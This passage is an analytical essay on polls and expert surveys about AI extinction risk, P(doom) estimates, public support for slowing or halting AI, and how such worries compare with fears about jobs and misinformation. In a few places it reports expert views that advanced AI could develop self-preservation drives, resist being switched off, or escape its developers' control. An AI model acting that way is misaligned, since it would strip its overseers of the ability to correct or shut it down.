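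### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The tournament's organizers tested this more directly, almost by accident. In a follow-up survey, they asked the same sample of college graduates about the same risks, but had them fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" instead of giving a percentage. To help, the organizers supplied ten examples of known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

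The graduates' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, in one answer format to 1 in 30 million in the other. Among 340 million Americans, a 2% risk means 6.8 million expected deaths, and 1 in 30 million means about 11. By the earlier comparison with road deaths, the first estimate would make AI deadlier than cars, and the second would hardly justify even a minor government response.

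Both formats affect the answers. A percentage scale encourages whole numbers between 1 and 99, so a person who thinks extinction extremely unlikely may write "1%" because it looks like the smallest available answer. The list of examples encourages lower estimates, because people who see lightning and the presidency listed naturally ask whether the end of humanity is less likely than those, and pick a number with a lot of zeros. Most of the graduates probably felt that extinction was possible but very unlikely, and turned that feeling into whatever kind of number the form required.

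The organizers did not run the 1-in-X version on experts or superforecasters. It is reasonable to guess that the format would affect their answers less, since many experts had settled views before the tournament and superforecasters work with small probabilities all the time. But a researcher who has never thought about extinction and gets the question in an emailed survey could be as easy to sway as a college graduate.

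The reaction to one such number in September 2026 is another reason to doubt that Americans have a standing estimate of 15%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many observers treated this as either a public-relations disaster or fear marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing, although Geoffrey Hinton had given 10% to 20% years before. Taken literally, the 2023 poll implies that over half the country should have found Hubinger's figure unsurprising or even a bit low.

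### Why the experts disagree

Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, informally called "P(doom)", range from roughly zero for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, to look for the beliefs behind these differences.

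Their answers tended to cluster into two outlooks. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Experts who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which would make them much harder to switch off. A machine without goals has no reason to resist its operators, so much of the disagreement about extinction stems from disagreement about whether future AI will be a tool or an agent.

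The respondents don't divide sharply into the two clusters. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. These views are consistent, since a risk can be real even if some people exaggerate it, but together they don't fit neatly into either cluster.

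Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Skeptics might worry more if they knew the arguments, but the pattern may also arise because people who already find the arguments convincing go on to study them. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. It included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship program to which Field belonged, and one in ten of the people invited took part.

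Experiments in which the two sides had to talk to each other give better evidence on whether arguments would close the gap. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues report that neither side changed the other's views much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers a smaller project with 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group, all of them domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

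Rethink Priorities' public median of 15% is a little below the concerned group's 20% and 125 times the skeptics' 0.12%. Whether the public underestimates the danger therefore depends on which experts we choose for the comparison, and we would have to choose them before knowing who is right. Averaging the two groups' figures doesn't solve this, because hardly anyone in either group believes the resulting estimate of about 10%, and it would change if the organizers had invited a different mix of people.

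Even though experts disagree, some of the public's answers are hard to defend. The 13% of Americans who gave extinction a probability of exactly zero were more confident than even the skeptical group, who had spent far longer on the question. People who told Politico's pollsters that AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity eventually also hold an extreme view, which only Yampolskiy and a few others share. Between those extremes, expert opinion gives little basis for calling an estimate of 1% too low or 15% too high.

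### Do experts put catastrophe first?

Expert opinion might still be a useful standard for priorities if specialists agreed that catastrophe was the main thing to worry about. Most don't.

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 answers, 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Hype (5.1%) also came up more often than existential risk.

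The 3.4% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0%, and "disempowerment" was another with 1.0%. The three categories together cover at most 8.4%, since the team could put one answer into several categories. Some fears of malicious use may also have been fears of mass death, such as the fear that a terrorist group would use AI to make a biological weapon.

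O'Donovan and colleagues take the result as a sign that researchers see AI as a normal technology instead of a potential superintelligence. That reads too much into a question about researchers' main worry. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches human abilities across the board, is inevitable. Only about 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. A researcher can expect very powerful AI, put the chance of extinction at 5%, and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

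The sample is also broad. It includes people who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, and over three-quarters of respondents worked at universities or research organizations. The team invited nearly 100,000 authors and analyzed 4,260 responses, so those who answered were unusually willing to take part. The survey is also more than two years old, a long time in AI, and researchers' worries may have changed since.

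*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 study described earlier, surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from universities, government AI safety institutes, policy bodies and large companies, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's reasons. No risk, catastrophic or otherwise, was a top-three concern for more than 26.8% of the specialists. If they had each picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of them on average.

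The experts were also concerned about risks outside their top three. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming nobody adds new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

These numbers are higher than a 5% chance of extinction, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also uses "catastrophic" for much smaller events. It includes any event that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or severe damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilization. US policymakers value a life at $10 million, so $100 billion equals 10,000 deaths, and the financial threshold is a hundred times lower than the threshold for deaths. An expert could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe while thinking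 AI is very unlikely to kill a million people.

Even with that definition, the figures are hard to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance of an AI event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together, those estimates imply roughly a 15% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, by an earlier date and with a far higher threshold for deaths. If their 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the implied probability is lower, and slow financial or political damage might count in the Delphi study without being a single "event". But experts who estimate 24 small probabilities in a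 row may also be rounding up, as the college graduates seem to have done when they answered in percentages.

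## Do majorities really favor slowing AI and treating extinction risk as a priority?

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and polls find this fairly consistently across different question wordings. The evidence that they want extinction risk treated as a global priority is older and more limited. Majorities agreed with the CAIS statement in two national polls in 2023, and no pollster appears to have asked a national sample about it since. Support for halting AI development depends heavily on the alternative offered. In one 2026 survey, it was 63% in one question and 21% in another.

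### Who agrees with the CAIS statement?

Rethink Priorities (2023) showed the statement to about 2,400 US adults on June 2 and 3, 2023, days after its publication. It estimated that 59% of the public agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. The results were almost the same when it asked whether respondents supported or opposed the statement, with 58% in support, 22% opposed and a few more people neutral.

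People could agree without being very alarmed. In the same survey, 68% worried "only a little bit" or not at all about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. Since 59% agreed, at least 27% of respondents must have both agreed and worried little, which is nearly half of those who agreed. These answers are consistent, since people can want governments to guard against a nuclear war that they seldom think about. But Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed might not support the specific policies that would put AI on a par with pandemics or nuclear weapons.

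Not everyone who disagreed dismissed the danger. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, their most common objection, mentioned by 36%, was that other priorities mattered more, and climate change came up particularly often. The statement puts AI next to pandemics and nuclear war, and a person can reject that ranking while accepting that the risk exists. In the June survey, only 13% of the public put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, so at least half of the 26% who disagreed thought it had some chance of happening. Their disagreement seems to be about priorities, though some may have ranked climate change higher because they thought AI much less likely to end in disaster.

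In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 voters on the same statement for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and 70% agreed. The 11-point difference from Rethink Priorities' result may come mainly from how many people gave a neutral answer, since 69% of Rethink Priorities' respondents who took a side agreed.

The later results come from much narrower groups. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, which is less surprising given that Rethink Priorities had found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24. In March 2026, 89 people at a Harvard book talk answered the question before and after the event, and agreement rose from 93% to 96%. They had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is enough to explain the 93% without any change in opinion across the country. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*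 raises the possibility that such high figures also partly reflect a wider rise in concern since 2023.

A national poll today would probably still find majority support. YouGov's measure of concern about AI ending the human race was almost the same in April 2026 as in April 2023, and nothing since then suggests a fall. This is still a guess, but a pollster could check it cheaply.

### Too fast, or about right?

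The evidence on pace is much more recent. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a joint polling center of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. The poll found that 64% of Americans said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, while 8% said too slowly. Another 27% said the pace was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

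AP-NORC's design makes this one of the more trustworthy polls on the subject. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults online and by phone between September 24 and 28. They came from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection, whereas people can sign themselves up for opt-in web panels. The stated margin of error, 2.9 points, appears to include the effect of weighting.

A few months earlier, an Economist/YouGov poll had found that even more people, 71%, thought AI was moving too fast, as Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports. The break-in at Hugging Face and the September calls for a slowdown both came between the two polls. The pollsters use different panels, so the lower number in September doesn't show that concern fell, but it does make it unlikely that those events caused a large increase.

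Someone can think AI is moving "too fast" and still oppose any law that would slow it down. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll asked Americans what US AI companies should do and offered four answers. 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down, so 77% favored going slower in some form. CBS News also found that month that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

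Support for safety rules is higher still. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% opposed this. When asked about "guardrails" in general, 74% called them very important and 17% somewhat important. The 86% figure is more useful, because hardly anyone is against guardrails and supporting them doesn't commit respondents to any particular policy.

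The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in the fall of 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. About half that share chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll a year later, after far more alarming news.

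### People who say yes, and people with no view

Acquiescence could be part of the explanation, since agreeing is polite and takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Suppose a fifth of respondents always agree and the others split evenly. Then 60% will agree with the statement, and 60% would also agree with its opposite. A pollster can detect this by showing half the sample a reversed version, such as "Extinction risk from AI should not be a global priority", and checking whether agreement with the two versions adds up to more than 100%.

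Nobody who polled on the CAIS statement seems to have tried that. Rethink Priorities randomized the order of the answers, which keeps the first one listed from gaining an advantage, but people who habitually agree can still choose "agree" wherever it appears. Asking about "support" has the same problem, because those people are just as likely to say yes.

Acquiescence can only have inflated agreement so much. Since 26% disagreed with the statement, yes-sayers would have to make up 33% of the public before everyone else's considered answers split evenly. That is a large share to have no opinion of their own, but a smaller one could easily have turned a modest majority into a comfortable one.

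The Future of Life Institute's survey shows clearer signs of trouble, because it asked people to rate several approaches to AI development separately. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation was the most popular approach, so at least 52% must have supported that too, and some must have supported both. Among respondents who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can do, 39% supported unrestricted development, though the group's two favorite approaches were heavy regulation and an immediate pause.

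In that survey, 23% of respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI, a result that is hard to take at face value. Some may have meant that extinction is too far-fetched to count. Others probably misread the question and meant that extinction would be bad.

None of this applies to the AP-NORC result. Respondents chose among three descriptions of the pace, so those who tend to agree with any statement had none to agree with.

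A balanced question does not remove nonattitudes, the answers people give when they have no prior view. If people give these answers more or less at random, they will often answer differently a few months later. National totals can still stay steady because random changes in opposite directions cancel out, so pollsters have to interview the same people twice to detect nonattitudes.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed the same 1,241 Americans twice, first in February and March and again in June and July. When asked whether AI's effect on the United States over the next 10 years would be positive or negative, people's first and second answers had a correlation of 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answers were no help in predicting the second.

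Opinions about AI's effects were about as stable as people's reports of their own behavior, which is a good result for an unfamiliar subject. The correlation between earlier and later answers was 0.64 for these opinions and 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month. The 0.64 would imply that 36% had no real view if those people chose at random, in the same overall proportions, and everyone else repeated their earlier answer exactly. But by the same reasoning, a third of Americans answered at random about their own AI use, which is surely wrong. Much of the movement must come from real changes and from small shifts between neighboring answers, such as "somewhat" and "very" negative. The 0.64 does exclude people who answered "not sure", who are the least likely to have a settled view.

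The Annenberg Public Policy Center has not published the same figure for its question on regulation, where 65% said in the winter that the government had done too little and 68% said so in the summer. Only 1% were unsure on that question, but in the winter 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 had a similar result. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 wanted a careful approach, but they disagreed about who should oversee AI. The industry itself was the choice of 28%, while 26% chose state governments and 24% chose Congress. Many people apparently have a firm view of which direction policy should take but are less settled on how to get there.

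### A halt compared with what?

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, which used both agree/disagree items and forced choices. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 8% disagreed. But when the choice was between mandatory safety standards and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 66% chose the standards and 21% chose the ban.

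Attributing that whole drop to acquiescence would be wrong because the two proposals differ. An AI system could be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. The standards option also required companies to prevent their models from evading human control. A voter who cares mainly about control could sensibly have agreed with the first statement and then chosen the standards.

The ban did much better against a weaker alternative. When the only other choice was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. Here are the main results on a halt side by side:

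| Poll | What respondents could choose | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, fall 2025 | Rate an immediate pause on its own | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options on pace, including slowing down | 30% |

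A majority of Americans support a halt when the alternative seems to be AI without restraints, but only between a fifth and a third choose one when milder restraints are available. It would therefore be misleading to say either that most Americans want a pause or that they reject one.

The answers are also consistent with one another, which is evidence that these are real preferences. In the AI Policy Institute's three main pairings, voters preferred standards to a ban, a ban to no regulation, and standards to no regulation (78% to 8%). People who were just picking whichever option sounded safest should have chosen the ban over the standards, and most voters didn't.

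A question about local data centers produced a similar result. 57% chose to ban a data center when the alternative was one with no AI rules. When guardrails were an option, support for the ban fell to 38%. The guardrails included job protections such as worker retraining, so some of the 19-point drop may have come from voters thinking about jobs rather than safety.

### When slowing down has a cost

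A preference for caution means little if people abandon it once it requires a sacrifice. Quinnipiac's 86% support for safety standards is a poor test of this. The question was worded to mention that the standards might slow development, but 77% of the same respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop, so for most of them a slowdown was another benefit of the standards.

Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% of people in the 2025 Axios Harris poll preferred companies to take their time over AI and "get it right the first time", even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly, even if that led to mistakes. Mentioning the delay makes this a better test, but "get it right the first time" is a generous way to describe going slowly. Real caution might delay breakthroughs and still not prevent mistakes.

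"Breakthroughs" is also vague, and respondents might have been less patient if the poll had mentioned a cancer drug. Medicine is the benefit of AI Americans most believe in. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% expected a negative one. It was the only one of 13 areas in which optimists outnumbered pessimists. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts, more than for any other reason. Asking people to weigh a five-year delay in new treatments against a stated reduction in risk would be a much harder test of their support for slowing AI than any question in these polls.

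In the Fox News poll, voters chose between a careful approach to AI that manages potential risks to the United States and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in 10 chose the careful approach, and 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement. The question mentions the rivalry but doesn't say that a careful United States would fall behind, so voters could assume that the country would manage the risks and still stay ahead. A blunter question would be whether they would still favor slowing down if China did not.

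Other poll results also suggest that the China argument has limited force with the public. In AP-NORC's poll, a little under half of Americans considered competing with China a highly important aim of AI policy, while about 8 in 10 said so of keeping AI under human control. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 5% thought AI would have a positive effect on US competition with China, while 43% expected a negative effect and 30% were unsure. A "negative" effect could mean that America falls behind or that the rivalry becomes more dangerous, but on either reading, very few people gave the answer that advocates of an AI race would hope for.

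International agreements could in principle let the United States slow down without falling behind, but the public only moderately supports them. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% supported coordinating with allies on standards, which would not bind China, and 26% were opposed. By comparison, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before a model's release.

Of the possible downsides of slowing AI, pollsters have tested slower economic growth the least. Most Americans told AP-NORC that growing the economy was a highly important goal for AI policy, which suggests that a clear warning about growth could reduce support for a slowdown. But people who expect AI to hurt the economy have no reason to think a slowdown would sacrifice growth. Early in 2026, 38% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI would have a negative effect on the economy over the next decade, and 19% expected a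 positive one.

### Does it matter who pays for the poll?

Advocacy groups benefit from reporting large majorities, so their polls deserve extra suspicion. The closest thing to a direct comparison is from June 2026, when the AI Policy Institute and Pew Research Center both asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 56% of likely voters were more concerned, and Pew found that 52% of adults were. The populations and wordings differ slightly, and the 4-point gap is within the AI Policy Institute's margin of error.

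Independent pollsters often report more support for safety rules than advocates do. The AI Policy Institute found that 71% favored mandatory safety testing before release and 78% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. Quinnipiac's 86% is higher than both. The comparison isn't exact, because web surveys record more undecided people than phone polls do, but it counts against the suspicion that advocates created this majority by wording their questions favorably.

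Sponsors have more influence over which questions get asked and what people read beforehand. Before answering questions about superhuman AI, the Future of Life Institute's respondents read that many researchers believe it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that critics warn of extreme risks and supporters promise enormous benefits. The text gives both sides, but it leaves respondents knowing more about superhuman AI than most Americans do, and the predicted speed of the transition is alarming.

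Some wording is more openly one-sided. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for a progressive advocacy group, asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, such as to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. Of the adults surveyed, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The question gives frightening examples and asks only whether such things *could* happen, so one might expect more than 63% to say yes, but leading questions do not always sway people much.

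A sponsor can also influence the conclusion through the alternatives it offers. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause, asked about a pause on its own and found majority support. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a ban and standards, and could report that they favor "safe deployment" over "an outright ban". Both results are probably accurate, but a reader who saw only one would misjudge how much support there is for a halt.

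Other polls have found larger party differences than the AI Policy Institute, which called them "negligible." In the Institute's survey, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose mandatory standards over no regulation. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans called the pace of AI too fast. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found the same 22-point gap on regulation, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying that the government had done too little. Under a Republican president, the Annenberg question is partly about the president, which may explain why the parties differ more on it.

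However, advocates do not seem to have invented the narrow gap between the parties on AI rules. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation in August 2026. Majorities of both parties wanted this even though the share with confidence in AI to act in the public interest had risen since late 2024 from 45% to 56% among Republicans and fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats.

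How a pollster recruits people may affect the results more than who funds the poll. In the AI Policy Institute's opt-in sample, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. Three surveys that selected people at random found the opposite age pattern. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older, and in the Fox News poll voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to favor a slower pace. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. The questions differ, but not enough, it seems, to explain the reversal. The young people who join opt-in panels may be unusually fond of technology, or may answer carelessly. Either way, the AI Policy Institute's sample probably understates how worried young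 Americans are.

### Slower for what reason?

Even a well-worded poll question about the pace of AI doesn't measure why people answer as they do. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune, is most concerned about jobs, including his own, and imagines self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He also mentions *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to exterminate humanity. He could tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast for either reason, or both, and his answer would look the same.

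Economic worries are certainly a large part of why people want AI to slow down. Tech Newsday reports that economic fairness was central to people's pessimism about AI in the May Economist/YouGov poll. In that poll, 71% thought AI was moving too fast, while 27% of voters told The Argument a few weeks later that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Even if all of that 27% wanted AI to slow down, at least 44% of the public would want the same without thinking extinction likely.

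That does not mean the 44% are all thinking about jobs. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely, with a chance of say 5%, would still have good reason to want AI slowed down. The Quinnipiac poll gives a higher estimate because the same people answered both questions. If 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, at least 50% must have said both. Counting only the 38% who were *very* concerned, the overlap could be as small as 15%. The true overlaps are probably much larger than these minimums, but they don't show why people want to slow AI down. Some of the people who worry about both survival and jobs would want to slow it down for the sake of jobs alone.

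Asking people directly for their reasons has not settled the matter. The Future of Life Institute's respondents rated six reasons not to develop superhuman AI, and 66% called potential extinction a good one. AI becoming impossible to control also got 66%, AI replacing human decision-making and power concentrating among AI's creators each got 65%, and the lowest-rated reason got 61%. Because the ratings were so close, it looks as if people were mostly expressing a general unease about superhuman AI and approving of any reason they were shown. The exception is the group that knew most about AI's current abilities, in which 79% called extinction a good reason and 66% said the same of the transformation of human society and values.

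In an AI Policy Institute poll that came closer to linking policy with catastrophe, 84% agreed that loss of control is a serious risk and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. Because the statement combined both claims, a voter who thought the risk was small but saw no harm in Congress looking into it could not say so.

Quinnipiac also asked respondents whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose people and 33% chose autonomous agents. The 52% are not necessarily less worried about mass death, since a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could also cause a catastrophe. But the two groups may want different remedies, because rules on who can use a model would help against terrorists but do little about a model that escapes its developers' control.

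Some opposition to the AI industry seems to grow without any change in what people think of AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between the winter and summer of 2026, while the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country barely moved, from 42% to 39%. Electricity bills or local politics could explain the rise, but it is hard to attribute to a fear of extinction, which should also have made people more pessimistic about AI in general.

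To measure how much the risk of catastrophe adds to support for slowing AI, a pollster could tell a random half of the sample to assume that AI poses no threat to human survival, then ask everyone how fast AI should be developed. Any drop in support among that half would show roughly how many people want to slow AI because of catastrophic risk alone. None of the surveys described here did this.

### What holds up

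The majority for slower development is solid. Independent pollsters find it as readily as advocates do, and it doesn't depend on people's tendency to agree with any statement they are given. The majority for binding safety standards is larger, and the evidence for it is just as strong. Both majorities hold when pollsters mention China or delayed breakthroughs, though nobody has tested whether they would hold if the policies meant real hardship. A halt has majority support only when the alternative is to do nothing.

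The 2023 majority for the CAIS statement was probably real too, but it shows that people approved of a goal, not that they demanded action. At least half the public now both wants AI slowed and worries about human survival. We don't know how many want AI slowed because of that worry, so the large majorities for slowing AI don't measure how seriously Americans take extinction.

They don't measure political demand either. In a May Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But only 6% of registered voters put AI among their top two issues in a survey that The Argument began the day after Fox published those results.

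## Do jobs, scams and deepfakes worry people more than catastrophe?

In surveys that ask about both, more Americans worry about misinformation, privacy and lost jobs than about AI or technology ending humanity, usually by a wide margin. But the order changes when pollsters ask what the government should ensure instead of what people fear. It also isn't necessarily a mistake to worry more about a likely harm than an unlikely one.

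The comparison only works within a single survey, because different pollsters ask different kinds of question. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, while 64% in a survey for the AI company Anthropic (2026) were worried about AI causing job loss. Together, those numbers suggest that people fear extinction more than unemployment. Comparing YouGov's 41% for the end of the human race with the 79% who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) suggests the opposite.

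### What people put at the top

In the early 2026 survey that found 41% concerned about technology ending the human race, YouGov also asked about technology's other effects. Concern was highest about misinformation, at 84%, compared with 83% for personal privacy and 79% for children's development. Only 14% were very concerned about the end of the human race. People who had worked in the technology industry answered much like everyone else, with 86% concerned about misinformation and 43% about the end of humanity.

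The question was about technology in general, so many of the 84% may have been thinking of social media. In both parties, far fewer people were concerned about the end of the human race than about misinformation. But among Republicans, concern about the end of the human race was almost as common as concern about technology's effect on the environment (37% versus 39%), while among Democrats it was much less common (46% versus 75%).

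These worries mostly add to one another. Since 84% were concerned about misinformation and 41% about extinction, at least 25% must have been concerned about both, which is three-fifths of everyone worried about extinction. (Whether warnings about extinction crowd out everyday concerns is a separate question, which only an experiment can answer.)

Anthropic's survey asked about AI by name and is by far the largest of these, with 51,993 respondents aged 16 and over. YouGov conducted it in November and December 2025. Respondents chose which of 20 possible harms personally concerned them, then rated how worried they were. Job loss came first at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (people losing the ability to think for themselves) at 56% and misinformation at 52%. A rogue AI destroying civilization came last at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs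 and their independent thinking*. Anthropic's leaders have publicly warned about AI, so the company had no obvious interest in that result.

In one survey, 84% of people worried about misinformation, compared with 52% in Anthropic's, though YouGov recruited both samples from its own panel. Anthropic's format probably explains much of the gap. Its respondents had to flag a harm before rating it, so they could skip any that seemed unimportant. The other survey asked about each harm in turn, which makes it easy to answer "somewhat concerned". In both surveys, though, about twice as many people worried about misinformation as about the end of humanity or civilization. That similar ratio is better evidence than either set of percentages, even if it is partly luck.

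A smaller study gave catastrophe a better chance of ranking high by explaining it first. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes how Clearer Thinking, a group that publishes studies and tools on reasoning, recruited 403 Americans online in October 2025. Participants read a short explanation of each of 16 concerns, in random order, and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, authoritarian control third, and job losses fourth.

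Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, ranked 13th, just behind people secretly passing off AI's work as their own. Its average score was still above "somewhat concerned", and it was described as able to end all life on earth if it went off the rails. The sample was small and most concerns had similar average scores, so many of the ranks below third could change in a repeat of the study. Only the top three stood out clearly from nearly everything else, so it is still clear that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worry Americans more than superintelligence does.

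Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 adults in May 2024 about eight possible outcomes of AI. Respondents worried most about faked photos and audio circulating to influence an election, with about 58% very or extremely concerned. Just over half were that concerned about AI-generated calls and messages that trick people into giving up personal information, and less than 30% were that concerned about robots caring for the elderly.

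Extinction was not on the list, so this study doesn't add to the evidence that deepfakes and scams worry people more than catastrophe. The closest item was the possibility of robots becoming conscious, with no mention of danger. The study does show that specific, familiar harms worry people more than robot nurses do.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll did ask about AI's effect on humanity. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) reports that the poll reached 4,446 adults in August 2025 and that job loss was not their top concern. TechRadar's *Coming for your job?* reports that 77% were concerned about political disruption and 71% about permanent job loss, while 47% considered AI bad for humanity. Someone can think AI is bad for humanity without expecting it to kill anyone, so the 47% probably overstates fear of catastrophe.

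### The worry about jobs is mostly about other people's

The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce jobs has grown quickly. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, 79% expect AI to reduce US jobs over the next 10 years, up from 73% in 2025. Only 6% expect AI to increase them, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The Quinnipiac University Poll found a steeper rise, with 70% saying in March 2026 that AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also finds that worry over job loss is increasing.

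The polls differ on which age group is most pessimistic. In Quinnipiac's, the youngest adults, born in 1997 or later, were the most pessimistic, with 81% expecting fewer opportunities. In Gallup's, the pessimistic share of adults under 30 rose from 62% to 75% in a year, but was still below the 84% among people aged 45 to 59.

All of these figures measure what people expect, not what worries them. A retired person might be certain that AI will eliminate jobs but not worry about it. The fair comparison is with the share who expect extinction, such as the 27% of voters who told The Argument it was likely. Compared that way, the gap between jobs and extinction is very large, though the two questions come from different surveys.

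Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier, and only 10% were very concerned. More than 70% of the same workers expected AI to reduce job opportunities, with little difference between white-collar and blue-collar workers. At least four in ten workers therefore expected fewer opportunities but weren't concerned about their own job becoming obsolete.

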